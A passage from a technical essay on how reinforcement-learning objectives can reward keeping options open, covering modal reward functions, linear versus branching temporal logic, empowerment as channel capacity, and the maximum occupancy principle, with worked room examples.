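Within each room, the three actions must tie in both layouts. The ties in A under the original layout force $a_1 = a_2 = a_3$, and the ties in B under the swapped layout force $b_1 = b_2 = b_3$. With the $a_i$ all equal, the ties in A under the swapped layout force $X_1 = X_2 = X_3$, so the designer must give all three outcomes the same value and can't single out $x_2$. If $a$, $b$ and $X$ are the common values, entering A is worth $p + \gamma a + \gamma^2 X$ in both layouts and entering B is worth $q + \gamma b + \gamma^2 X$ in both, so swapping the rooms can't reverse the preference between them.

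### What it takes to express a task

Skalse and Abate say that a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. The difficulty mostly disappears if we require only that a single desired policy be optimal. In any one environment, a designer can make any deterministic stationary policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. In the rooms example, a single reward function even works for both layouts, because rewarding $x_2$ makes it optimal to enter the right room.

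Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard because learning algorithms rarely find an optimal policy in complex environments such as robotics. The reward function therefore has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

I think another good reason is that people usually want an agent to keep its options open while it does something else. Suppose the agent has a job that gives a reward of 2 per step in $x_1$, and the designer adds 1 per step in $x_2$, hoping to keep $x_2$ available. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is to end up in $x_1$, which is worth $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$ through either room, so the agent is indifferent between A and B and the added reward has no effect. A modal bonus for entering a room with access to $x_2$ would break the tie and still leave the agent free to do its job in $x_1$.

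The proof used only two policies in two layouts, so the impossibility doesn't require a ranking of every policy. It applies to any standard under which reaching $x_1$ through the right room is better than reaching it through the wrong one.

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of defining a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than every other policy;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
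- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of some fixed length.

When the task is a set of acceptable policies, they usually also require those policies to have exactly equal value, as optimal policies do. They allow only deterministic policies and judge each by its value from the start state. A Markov reward function depends only on the present step. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task that no such function expresses.

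Their example has two states with two actions in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal, although it is unacceptable. A fixed reward function cannot express "always move in the same direction" in a grid world for the same reason, since a policy that combines moves from several optimal policies is itself optimal.

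In the proof for trajectories, the two good trajectories use different actions in the two states, and the two bad ones use the same action in both. Each pair contains every combination of state and action exactly once, so both pairs have the same total return. The good trajectories therefore can't both have higher returns than both bad ones.

Abel and colleagues even find a task that no reward function can express although it has only one acceptable policy. Another policy differs from the acceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches, so the two always have the same return. The example shows how little a return depends on what an agent would have done in other states, though it looks like a technicality.

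Such failures also occur in randomly chosen cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Theorem 4.1 and Theorem 3 describe different limits. No reward function expresses the two-action task even in one fully known environment, because a Markov reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on the policy's choice in another. "Enter a room from which you can reach $x_2$" is easy to express as a reward in any one environment and becomes a problem only when the environment can vary.

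Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 is closer to Skalse and Abate's result. It states that, for some tasks and sets of environments, each environment has a reward function that expresses the task, but no single reward function expresses it in all of them. In that theorem, the designer wants the same policies in every environment. In a modal task, the desired policies depend on the environment, so the designer has even more need to know the environment.

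### Computing the reward from a model

One objection is that the designer may know the environment, in which case the first part of Theorem 3 provides an ordinary reward function and the second part doesn't matter. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for designing rewards in a known environment. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are its expected discounted visits to each state and action. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

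Skalse and Abate reply that constructing the reward this way is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment. To tell the agent to stay able to return, the designer would have to list every state from which it can get back. They argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is largely to let people specify tasks for agents in unknown environments.

The point about labour seems weak to me. If the model is available and not too large, a program can make the list by working backwards from the start state, adding each state that has an action with some chance of leading to a state already on the list. But this program takes the transition function as input and returns a reward for each state and action, so it is a modal reward function. A designer who uses it has specified a fixed rule for producing reward functions, as Skalse and Abate recommend, rather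 than a fixed reward function.

The point about knowledge is stronger. Suppose the designer computes rewards for the original layout, giving the agent 1 for entering B, and then deploys it in a building with the swapped layout. The agent will go straight into the room with no access to $x_2$. Differences like this between a simulator and the real world are common, and Skalse and Abate give them as a reason to want modal tasks. An agent that avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state has some margin for error if the simulator understates the danger, whereas an agent that avoids only the unsafe states may stop right next to one.

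An agent that learns a model of its environment could also compute its own reward from that model and update the reward as the model improves. Empowerment is one such reward, since the agent calculates it from the environment's dynamics.

### Adding information to the state

Another objection is that the designer can put more into the state. This worked for Kreps's uncertain tastes, where including the payoffs in the state turned option value into ordinary expected reward. Here, the state could record the layout as well as the room. A single transition function then covers both layouts, and an ordinary reward function can give 1 for entering B in the original layout or A in the swapped one.

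This is correct, but it only covers layouts the designer thought of in advance. For each one, the designer still has to work out which rooms give access to $x_2$. The agent must also observe the layout before it chooses a room, or it won't know which reward to expect.

Adding a memory of the past is a more common way to enlarge the state, but it doesn't help here. Many researchers do this with reward machines, finite-state machines that track events as the agent acts and determine the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task that gives a reward of 1 for taking gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for taking platinum. The reward depends on both the agent's location and the machine's state. The paper extends reward machines to noisy rewards, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to tasks that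 involve counting, which a finite-state machine can't do in general.

All of these machines compute reward from the agent's history. In the swapped rooms, the policy that enters B and takes action 1 produces the same complete history in both layouts, so any reward that depends only on history must be the same in both, however much memory it uses. The proof of non-vacuity therefore applies to reward machines as well as Markov rewards.

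Other work on specifying objectives has mostly extended reward functions in other directions. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the expressive power of many formal languages for objectives. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as notation whose meaning is a preference between policies. They tabulate eleven such notations, including average reward, risk-sensitive objectives, reward machines and programs that produce rewards, and rate most of them as more expressive than Markov reward. But the table, which they describe as non-exhaustive, has no entry for objectives about what an agent could have done.

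### Linear and branching time

Computer scientists who verify programs encountered the same distinction. They may want to check, for example, that a user can always restart a system, whether or not anyone ever does. Only one of two standard logics for such properties can express this.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single path through the system, and the system satisfies the formula if all of its paths do. LTL can express "the system restarts infinitely often" or "every request eventually gets a response". In computation tree logic (CTL), a formula is true or false of a state, and it can refer to all the paths that start there or to the existence of one. The instruction to stay able to return is

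$$\mathrm{AG}\,(\mathrm{EF}\ \mathit{start})$$

Here $\mathrm{AG}$ means "on all paths, at every point", and $\mathrm{EF}$ means "on some path, at some point". From every point the agent could reach, some path must lead back to the start. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, warns against leaving out "on some path". Without it, the formula would require every path to keep returning, which is the same mistake as rewarding the agent for going back.

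Lecture slides by the computer scientist Mike Gordon contain a short proof that LTL cannot express "can always reach a state where $P$ is true". Consider two systems:

- In the larger system, there are two states. $P$ is false in $s_0$ and true in $s_1$. From $s_0$ the system can stay or move to $s_1$, and from $s_1$ it can only stay.
- In the smaller system, there is only $s_0$, and the system stays there forever.

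The smaller system's only path is also a path of the larger one, so any LTL formula that is true on all paths of the larger system is also true on all paths of the smaller one. But it is always possible to reach $P$ in the larger system and never in the smaller one, so no LTL formula can express the property that $P$ is always reachable.

Staying in $s_0$ forever is the same path in both systems, just as sitting in an office is the same history whether or not the door is locked. LTL formulas and ordinary reward functions are evaluated on each path without regard to the other paths available, whereas CTL formulas and modal reward functions depend on the system's transitions. This is why Skalse and Abate say that LTL does not express modal statements in their sense, even though logicians classify it as a modal logic.

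The timing of a choice can also matter. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) uses a textbook example of two vending machines that take a payment and then provide either soda or beer. The first machine keeps both drinks possible after the payment and selects one at the last step. The second blocks one of the two selection buttons as soon as the customer has paid. Both machines allow the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula about payments and drinks can distinguish them, but a CTL formula can by requiring that both drinks are still possible just after the payment.

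CTL cannot express everything that LTL can. Kfoury (2018) notes in *Model-Checking* that no CTL formula is equivalent to the LTL formula for "from some point on, $a$ is always true".

CTL is also limited as a way to measure options because $\mathrm{EF}$ does not distinguish choice from chance. In the vending machine example, the customer has no control over the drink in either machine. Likewise, $\mathrm{EF}\ x_2$ is true in room C because one of the paths from C leads to $x_2$, although the agent can do nothing to make that happen. An extension called alternating-time temporal logic can express what particular players can bring about. If chance is one player and the agent another, the agent can bring about $x_2$ from B but not from C. Another extension, probabilistic CTL (PCTL), can express, for instance, that the agent is able to reach $x_2$ with a probability of at least 1/2. This is true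 in B and false in C, where the probability is 1/3 whatever the agent does.

### Learning a modal task

Theorem 3 doesn't rule out agents learning modal tasks. An agent that learns from experience can also learn what it is able to do, and its reward can depend on that. Skalse and Abate outline such a method in an appendix but did not implement or test it.

One formulation starts with a set of side tasks, called affordances. Each has its own reward function $R_i$ and discount factor $\gamma_i$, and its optimal value $V_i^*(s)$ measures how well the agent could do at that task from state $s$. The agent's actual reward can depend on these values as well as on the states and actions. The reward then depends on the transition function only through these few values, which the agent can estimate.

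One side task is enough for the rooms. It gives a reward of 1 for entering $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. Its optimal value $V_1^*$ is 0 in A, 1 in B and 1/3 in C, and if the contents of A and B swap, their values swap too. A designer can therefore express the task for both layouts by giving the agent a reward equal to $V_1^*$ of whichever room it enters, and no reward afterwards. The agent can still take any outcome.

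For the instruction to stay able to return, Skalse and Abate use a side task that pays 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor close to 1. If $R$ is the reward for the agent's main job, they suggest the combined reward

$$R(s,a,s') \cdot \tanh\big(V_1^*(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The function $\tanh$ is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large numbers, so the agent earns its normal reward where returning is easy and nothing where it is impossible. This particular formula is only safe if the main job never pays negative rewards. An agent that loses 1 at every step until it finishes a job could stop the losses by entering a state with no way back.

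Their other example is the instruction never to enter a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe state. The side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the designer subtracts the side task's optimal value from the main reward. The penalty is 1 if the agent could enter an unsafe state in one step, 0.7 if it would need two steps, and about 0.04 if it would need ten.

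The agent keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action for every side task, and another for the actual reward. It updates the side-task estimates with an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which learns the value of the best behaviour even while the agent behaves differently. It needs such a method because it has to learn how well it could do at tasks it mostly isn't pursuing. The agent then uses the current estimates to calculate its actual reward and learns from that in the usual way. Skalse and Abate expect that one could prove this converges to an optimal policy in small environments, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

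They also suggest replacing the side tasks with PCTL formulas and letting the reward depend on which formulas are true. Other researchers have developed reinforcement learning methods for checking such formulas in an MDP. Algorithms also exist for some modal tasks, including the side-effect penalties that a later section covers.

Exploration will probably be difficult for any of these methods. Skalse and Abate worry that an agent that mostly takes the actions it currently thinks best will neglect the parts of the environment that would teach it about its side tasks. In the rooms, an agent that always takes action 1 will never discover that action 2 leads to $x_2$ from B, so it will continue to value A and B equally. The problem is worse for "stay able to return", because an agent that has to try everything will sometimes go through doors that lock behind it. It then breaks the instruction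 while learning to follow it, and can continue learning only if someone resets the environment.

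## Empowerment: options measured as channel capacity

Skalse and Abate's method for learning modal tasks requires a designer to name the side tasks that matter, such as reaching $x_2$. Empowerment is a modal reward that needs no such list, because it depends only on how many different results the agent's actions can have and how reliably the agent can bring them about.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general measure of how well placed an organism is. They took the idea partly from board games such as Othello, where players with more legal moves do better on average. Money in the bank and high rank in a group of chimpanzees are similarly useful because they give their holder more options. But counting moves isn't enough, as the three rooms show, so Klyubin and colleagues used information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication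 over noisy lines.

### From entropy to empowerment

The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference that knowing $X$ makes:

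$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

In a communication channel, a sender chooses $X$ and a receiver sees $Y$. The channel determines how likely each $Y$ is for each $X$, and the sender decides how often to use each $X$. The capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ that the sender can achieve by choosing those frequencies.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a channel from its actions to its own sensors. The signal is a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, and the agent receives whatever its sensors register after the last one. If the agent can see the whole state, as in an ordinary MDP, the $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is

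$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

High empowerment means that someone who saw only the final state could work out a lot about what the agent had done, even though nobody is really sending a message. This is possible only if different actions lead to different states.

In the three rooms, one step is enough. If the agent takes each action with probability 1/3, the terms are:

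| Room | $H(S')$ | $H(S' \mid A)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| C | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

No other action probabilities would raise these numbers, so the last column is also the empowerment of each room. Room C scores zero because its outcome depends only on chance. That outcome is as uncertain as in B, but knowing the action doesn't reduce the uncertainty. This measure therefore counts the chance of $x_2$ in C as no option, rather than a third of one.

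If A and B swap contents, their scores swap too, as a reward for having options requires.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. It therefore ranks menus by size, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do, except that two actions with the same result count once. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. If the agent couldn't tell $x_2$ from $x_3$, its empowerment in room B would be only 1 bit. But Sen's car with the defective gearbox still counts in full as long as the agent can tell it from the good one, and control over things nobody cares about also counts in full.

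Unreliable actions add less to empowerment. Suppose each exit in room B leads to its intended outcome 90% of the time and to each of the other two outcomes 5% of the time. The room's empowerment falls from 1.58 to 1.02 bits, so three fairly reliable exits provide about as much empowerment as two perfectly reliable ones.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In these examples, equal probabilities are best by symmetry. For other channels, researchers usually find the maximum with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. To see how it works, take another room, D, where action 1 leads to $x_1$, action 2 leads to $x_2$, and action 3 tosses a fair coin between them. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for the actions and repeats three steps:

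1. Work out how likely each outcome is under the present action probabilities, $p(s') = \sum_a p(a)\, p(s' \mid a)$.
2. For each action, measure how far its results differ from that average: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

The average of $d(a)$ under the present probabilities is the mutual information, which serves as the current estimate of capacity.

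In the first round, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have probability 1/2. Action 1 makes $x_1$ certain, so $d(1) = \log_2 2 = 1$, and likewise $d(2) = 1$. Action 3 gives each outcome probability 1/2, which matches the average, so $d(3) = 0$. The estimate is 2/3 of a bit. The algorithm then doubles the probabilities of actions 1 and 2, keeps the probability of action 3 the same, and rescales, which gives 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

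| Updates | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 |

The estimate approaches 1 bit as the probability of choosing the coin toss approaches zero, so room D has the same empowerment as a room with only two reliable exits. The outcome probabilities stay at 1/2 in this example, so the $d$ values never change. In a less symmetric channel, both change in every round.

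*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why mutual information should be maximised over action probabilities, although giving every action the same probability would be simpler. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct choices. The problem grows with longer plans. The paper describes a state with two distinct choices, from which careless sequences of actions end in a trap. With maximisation, the effective number of choices (2 to the power of the mutual information) stays at 2. With equal probabilities, it falls from 2 for one step to 1.14 for five, because most long sequences end in the trap.

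### Plans made in advance and plans that use feedback

The definition above is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, each action can depend on what the agent has seen so far.

Suppose a lift takes the agent to one of three copies of room B, chosen uniformly at random. Action 1 leads to $x_1$ in the first copy, $x_2$ in the second and $x_3$ in the third, and the other actions rotate through the outcomes in the same way. If the agent fixes its plan before the lift moves, it gets each outcome with probability 1/3 whatever the plan, so its open-loop empowerment is 0, as in room C. But if it observes which copy it is in before acting, it can choose any of the three outcomes.

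To count this kind of control, Philippe Capdepuy proposed using directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

$$I(A^n \to S^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t}; S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

At each step, this adds only the information that the actions provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states provide. In the lift example, the first step adds nothing, and the second adds $\log_2 3$. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of this sum over all policies that may use the history. It is never lower than the open-loop version, partly because it covers the whole path and not just the last state.

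Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most settings, and the closed-loop version is much harder to compute. Both remain in use. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from directed information, while *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the open-loop definition. The closed-loop version seems a better measure of options, since few people would say the agent in the lift lacks the option of $x_2$.

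### What the agent could do and what it does

The maximum in the definition ranges over every way the agent could act. Effective empowerment is the information the agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows, without the maximum. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this on-policy empowerment. It can't exceed the capacity, which is also called potential empowerment.

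Potential and effective empowerment can differ widely. An agent in room B that wants $x_1$ always takes action 1. Its potential empowerment is 1.58 bits, but its effective empowerment is 0 because a fully predictable action carries no information. An agent that picks at random in B has an effective empowerment of 1.58 bits. Any deterministic policy has a one-step effective empowerment of zero in every state, so only potential empowerment measures the options available to an agent whether or not it takes them.

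The maximising distribution is used to calculate a state's empowerment, not to choose the agent's actions. At the start state, the agent can enter any of three rooms, so one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits, and the distribution that achieves it enters each room a third of the time. An agent that seeks empowerment instead enters B every time, because B is the only room with any empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising policy "a device for scoring the state". Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, likewise keep two separate distributions, one used only to estimate empowerment and another that controls the agent.

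### Turning the score into an objective

Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt point out in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) that a score for the current state doesn't determine which action to take. The simplest way to choose one is greedy ascent, where the agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state. This is how the agent above ends up in B.

Once in room B, the agent has to leave for one of three outcomes. Its empowerment is zero in all of them, so it has no preference between them. But suppose B also has a fourth action, waiting. The room then has four distinguishable results and an empowerment of 2 bits, so a greedy agent will wait there forever to keep the other three outcomes available.

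A greedy agent also stops at the first local peak. If it is in the middle of a small room, it won't go down a narrow corridor to reach a large hall, because each step into the corridor lowers its empowerment. An agent that instead treats empowerment as a reward and maximises the discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma^t \mathcal{E}(s_t)$, will cross the corridor if the hall is large enough and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

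Accumulating the score over time does not solve the waiting problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting in B forever is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ bits. Suppose the agent also has a job in $x_1$ that gives a reward of 6 per step, and the designer adds $\beta$ for each bit of empowerment in the agent's present state. Leaving for $x_1$ is worth $2\beta + 54$ and waiting is worth $20\beta$, so the agent never starts the job if $\beta$ is above 3.

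### The unified Bellman principle

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, study two ways of adding empowerment to an ordinary reward. In the first, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)$$

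Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(a \mid s', s)$ is the probability that an observer who knows the policy would assign to $a$ after seeing the state change from $s$ to $s'$. The ratio is large when the action was hard to predict beforehand but obvious afterwards. The average of its logarithm is one-step effective empowerment.

In the second method, the designer first finds the policy that maximises accumulated effective empowerment without any outside reward. The designer then gives each state a fixed bonus equal to the amount of information that this policy's actions carry there, and finds a different policy that maximises the reward plus the bonus.

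Room B, without the waiting action, shows the difference. Its three outcomes have discounted values of 54, 27 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$ and each bit worth $\beta = 9$, the best policy under the first method takes each action with probability proportional to $2^{v/9}$, where $v$ is the discounted value of its outcome. The weights are 64, 8 and 1.

| In room B | Reward only | Effective empowerment added | Fixed bonus added |
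|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average discounted reward | 54 | 50.3 | 54 |
| Bits the agent gets credit for | 0 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Total value of B | 54 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

Room A is worth 54 in every column, so both methods break its tie with B. Under the first method, the agent gets credit only for options it sometimes uses, and it gives up 3.7 in reward to earn that credit. The fixed bonus is closer to what people usually mean by option value, because the agent gets credit for having the options even though it always takes $x_1$.

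Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, replace the weight $\beta$ with a threshold on expected return. Their goal-directed empowerment is the capacity of the same channel when the agent may use only action distributions whose expected return meets the threshold. In B, the capacity is the full 1.58 bits for any threshold up to 27, the expected return when all actions are equally likely. It is 0 at a threshold of 54, where the agent must always take action 1. A threshold of 50.3 leaves 0.60 bits, the same compromise as in the table. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that giving up some return to keep options open can benefit agents whose goals change often and unexpectedly.

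In the first of Leibfried and colleagues' methods, the reward for an action also changes as the policy changes. If the agent takes all three actions in B equally often, the reward for each is 1.58 bits. If it shifts to taking action 1 on 90% of occasions and the others on 5% each, the reward for action 1 falls to 0.15 bits and the reward for action 2 rises to 4.32. The more the agent favours an action, the less information that action carries, and the more the agent would gain by trying another. No fixed reward $R(s,a)$ has this effect. With fixed rewards, if a policy that mixes several actions is optimal, so is a policy that always takes one of them.

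The usual proof that the Bellman equation has a unique solution assumes fixed rewards, so Leibfried and colleagues had to prove uniqueness for their own version. They show that unique optimal values exist when the outside reward is bounded, and that an agent can find them by repeatedly updating its estimates, with a loop much like Blahut–Arimoto inside every update. The second method needs no such proof for its final stage, because its bonus doesn't change with the policy. But if the agent is still learning how its environment works, the bonus will change as the agent improves its model.

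Leibfried and colleagues also tested neural-network versions of both methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Both learned faster at first than standard algorithms on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the first method sped up early learning for a four-legged robot and the second helped a hopping robot and a humanoid, but neither consistently beat soft actor-critic, a leading algorithm at the time. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that reward and empowerment sometimes conflict, which is plausible, since in the rooms $x_1$ has the highest reward and no empowerment.

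### Early demonstrations

According to Salge and colleagues, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gave the first demonstration, using a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could stay put or move in four directions. Since the maze was deterministic, five-step empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach within five moves. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 cells to about 46. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is interesting because the agent can calculate empowerment from its local surroundings, while average distance depends on the whole maze.

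In another early experiment, an agent moved around an open grid containing a box. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment was higher near it, because the agent could end up in the same cell with the box left in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference. A box that the agent couldn't push lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's movement, whether or not the agent could see it.

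Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The centre scored higher than the corners. A waiting passenger raised the score of the passenger's location and its surroundings, and once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination's score rose instead. The scores rose because the taxi had an extra action available, picking up or dropping off the passenger. The increases matched where a taxi driver should go next, although the calculation included no reward for delivering anyone.

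The best-known demonstrations involve balancing a pole. Klyubin and colleagues tried this in 2008 with a coarse grid of states and known dynamics, and Jung and colleagues extended it to continuous states and to agents that had to learn the dynamics. An agent that greedily increases its empowerment, looking only a few steps ahead, swings the pole up and keeps it there. Empowerment is higher near the upright position because small pushes in opposite directions soon lead to very different angles, whereas a hanging pole swings back after either. Karl and colleagues mapped empowerment for a pendulum and found that it peaks when the pendulum is upright and still.

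Jung and colleagues chose tasks where success means keeping a system under control for as long as possible, and losing control is close to what low empowerment measures, so their results don't show that empowerment finds the goal in general. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out the state someone wants if that state has low empowerment.

### Horizon and cost

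Empowerment depends heavily on the number of steps $n$, and there is no general rule for choosing $n$. At the start state of the rooms example, one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits because there are three rooms, and two-step empowerment is also 1.58 bits because there are three outcomes. If someone locks rooms A and C, the one-step score drops to 0 but the two-step score doesn't change.

With a short horizon, empowerment misses important features of the environment. Salge and colleagues note that when $n = 1$, an agent with walls just beyond its next step scores the same as one in an open field. But a long horizon can make all states score the same. In 100 steps, an agent in the maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits and the agent has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful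 to see any structure in the world. Scores are also equal if the agent can sense all its past actions, since every sequence then has a different result. Empowerment over $n$ steps gives full weight to a state exactly $n$ steps away and none to a state one step further, whereas discounting reduces the weight of states gradually with distance.

In continuous worlds, the amount of noise is another arbitrary choice. Without noise, any two actions that differ at all can have distinguishable results, and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations. The amount they add determines how different two results must be to count as distinct.

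The cost of computation has been the main practical obstacle. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. In Jung and colleagues' method for continuous states, the work in each round of Blahut–Arimoto grows with the square of that number. In deterministic worlds a program can avoid this by simply counting reachable states. For noisy ones, researchers have tried several shortcuts:

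- Keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extend them from where they end, and repeat.
- Assume that the final state depends linearly on the actions, plus Gaussian noise. The capacity then has a standard solution called water-filling, which puts most of a limited effort into the directions where it has most effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses this method.
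- Train a neural network to estimate empowerment from experience. Zhao and colleagues combine this with the linear approximation.

### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that maximises empowerment may wait in room B forever. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose an objective that rewards an agent for using its options. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. With a weight of 1 on the variety of actions and $\lambda$ on the variety of states, it maximises the expected value of

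$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( H(A \mid s_t) + \lambda H(S' \mid s_t, a_t) \big)$$

Like effective empowerment, this reward depends on the policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, up to the choice of weights, it is the only measure that is larger for less likely paths, varies smoothly with their probability, and adds up over the parts of a path.

Noise is treated in opposite ways by the two objectives: empowerment subtracts the entropy $H(S' \mid A)$, and occupancy adds it whenever $\lambda$ is positive. If an agent that has reached an outcome can only stay there, the rooms score as follows, in bits:

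| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Occupancy, $\lambda = 0$ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Occupancy, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.17 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the rooms tie, because the agent can vary its actions equally well in all of them, even though the actions in A all lead to $x_1$. The optimal value then has the same form as in the discounted logit model, which also gives credit for copies. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent prefers C, where it controls nothing. Occupancy is therefore a poor measure of options in a single room. The argument for using it depends on the behavior it produces over longer periods, when the agent has to avoid states such as death that would end all variety.

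Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Moving used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms and headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food, and acted at random just often enough to survive as long as the occupancy agent, stayed near one food source most of the time. An agent that moved entirely at random died before it got far.

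They then made one room noisy, so that any action there sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger $\lambda$ spent more time in that room, as we would expect from the table. Agents with a higher discount factor spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get to food from it.

In the same grid, an agent that greedily maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With a pole on a cart, a three-step empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent swung it widely without dropping it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that their principle produces much more variable behaviour. It clearly does, but their agent was maximising variability. Salge and colleagues never intended empowerment to make an agent explore, and standing in the middle of the room is a good way for an agent to keep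 its options open.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sees both empowerment and occupancy as favouring variety under a constraint. The constraint in empowerment is that the agent must control the variety. Kiefer argues that occupancy implicitly requires the agent to survive, and that this is why the agent in the four rooms appears to have goals.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a form of altruism. An agent shares a grid with a pet that moves at random, and the agent can open or close a fence that confines the pet. With $\lambda = 0$ the fence is open about half the time, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is almost always open. Leaving it open means the agent gives up some variety in its own actions, since it could otherwise keep opening and closing the fence. But the agent values the pet's freedom only because the pet is unpredictable. If the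 pet always walked the same route, letting it out would add nothing to the entropy of the next state, even if the pet wanted to get out.

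## POWER: options measured by average optimal value

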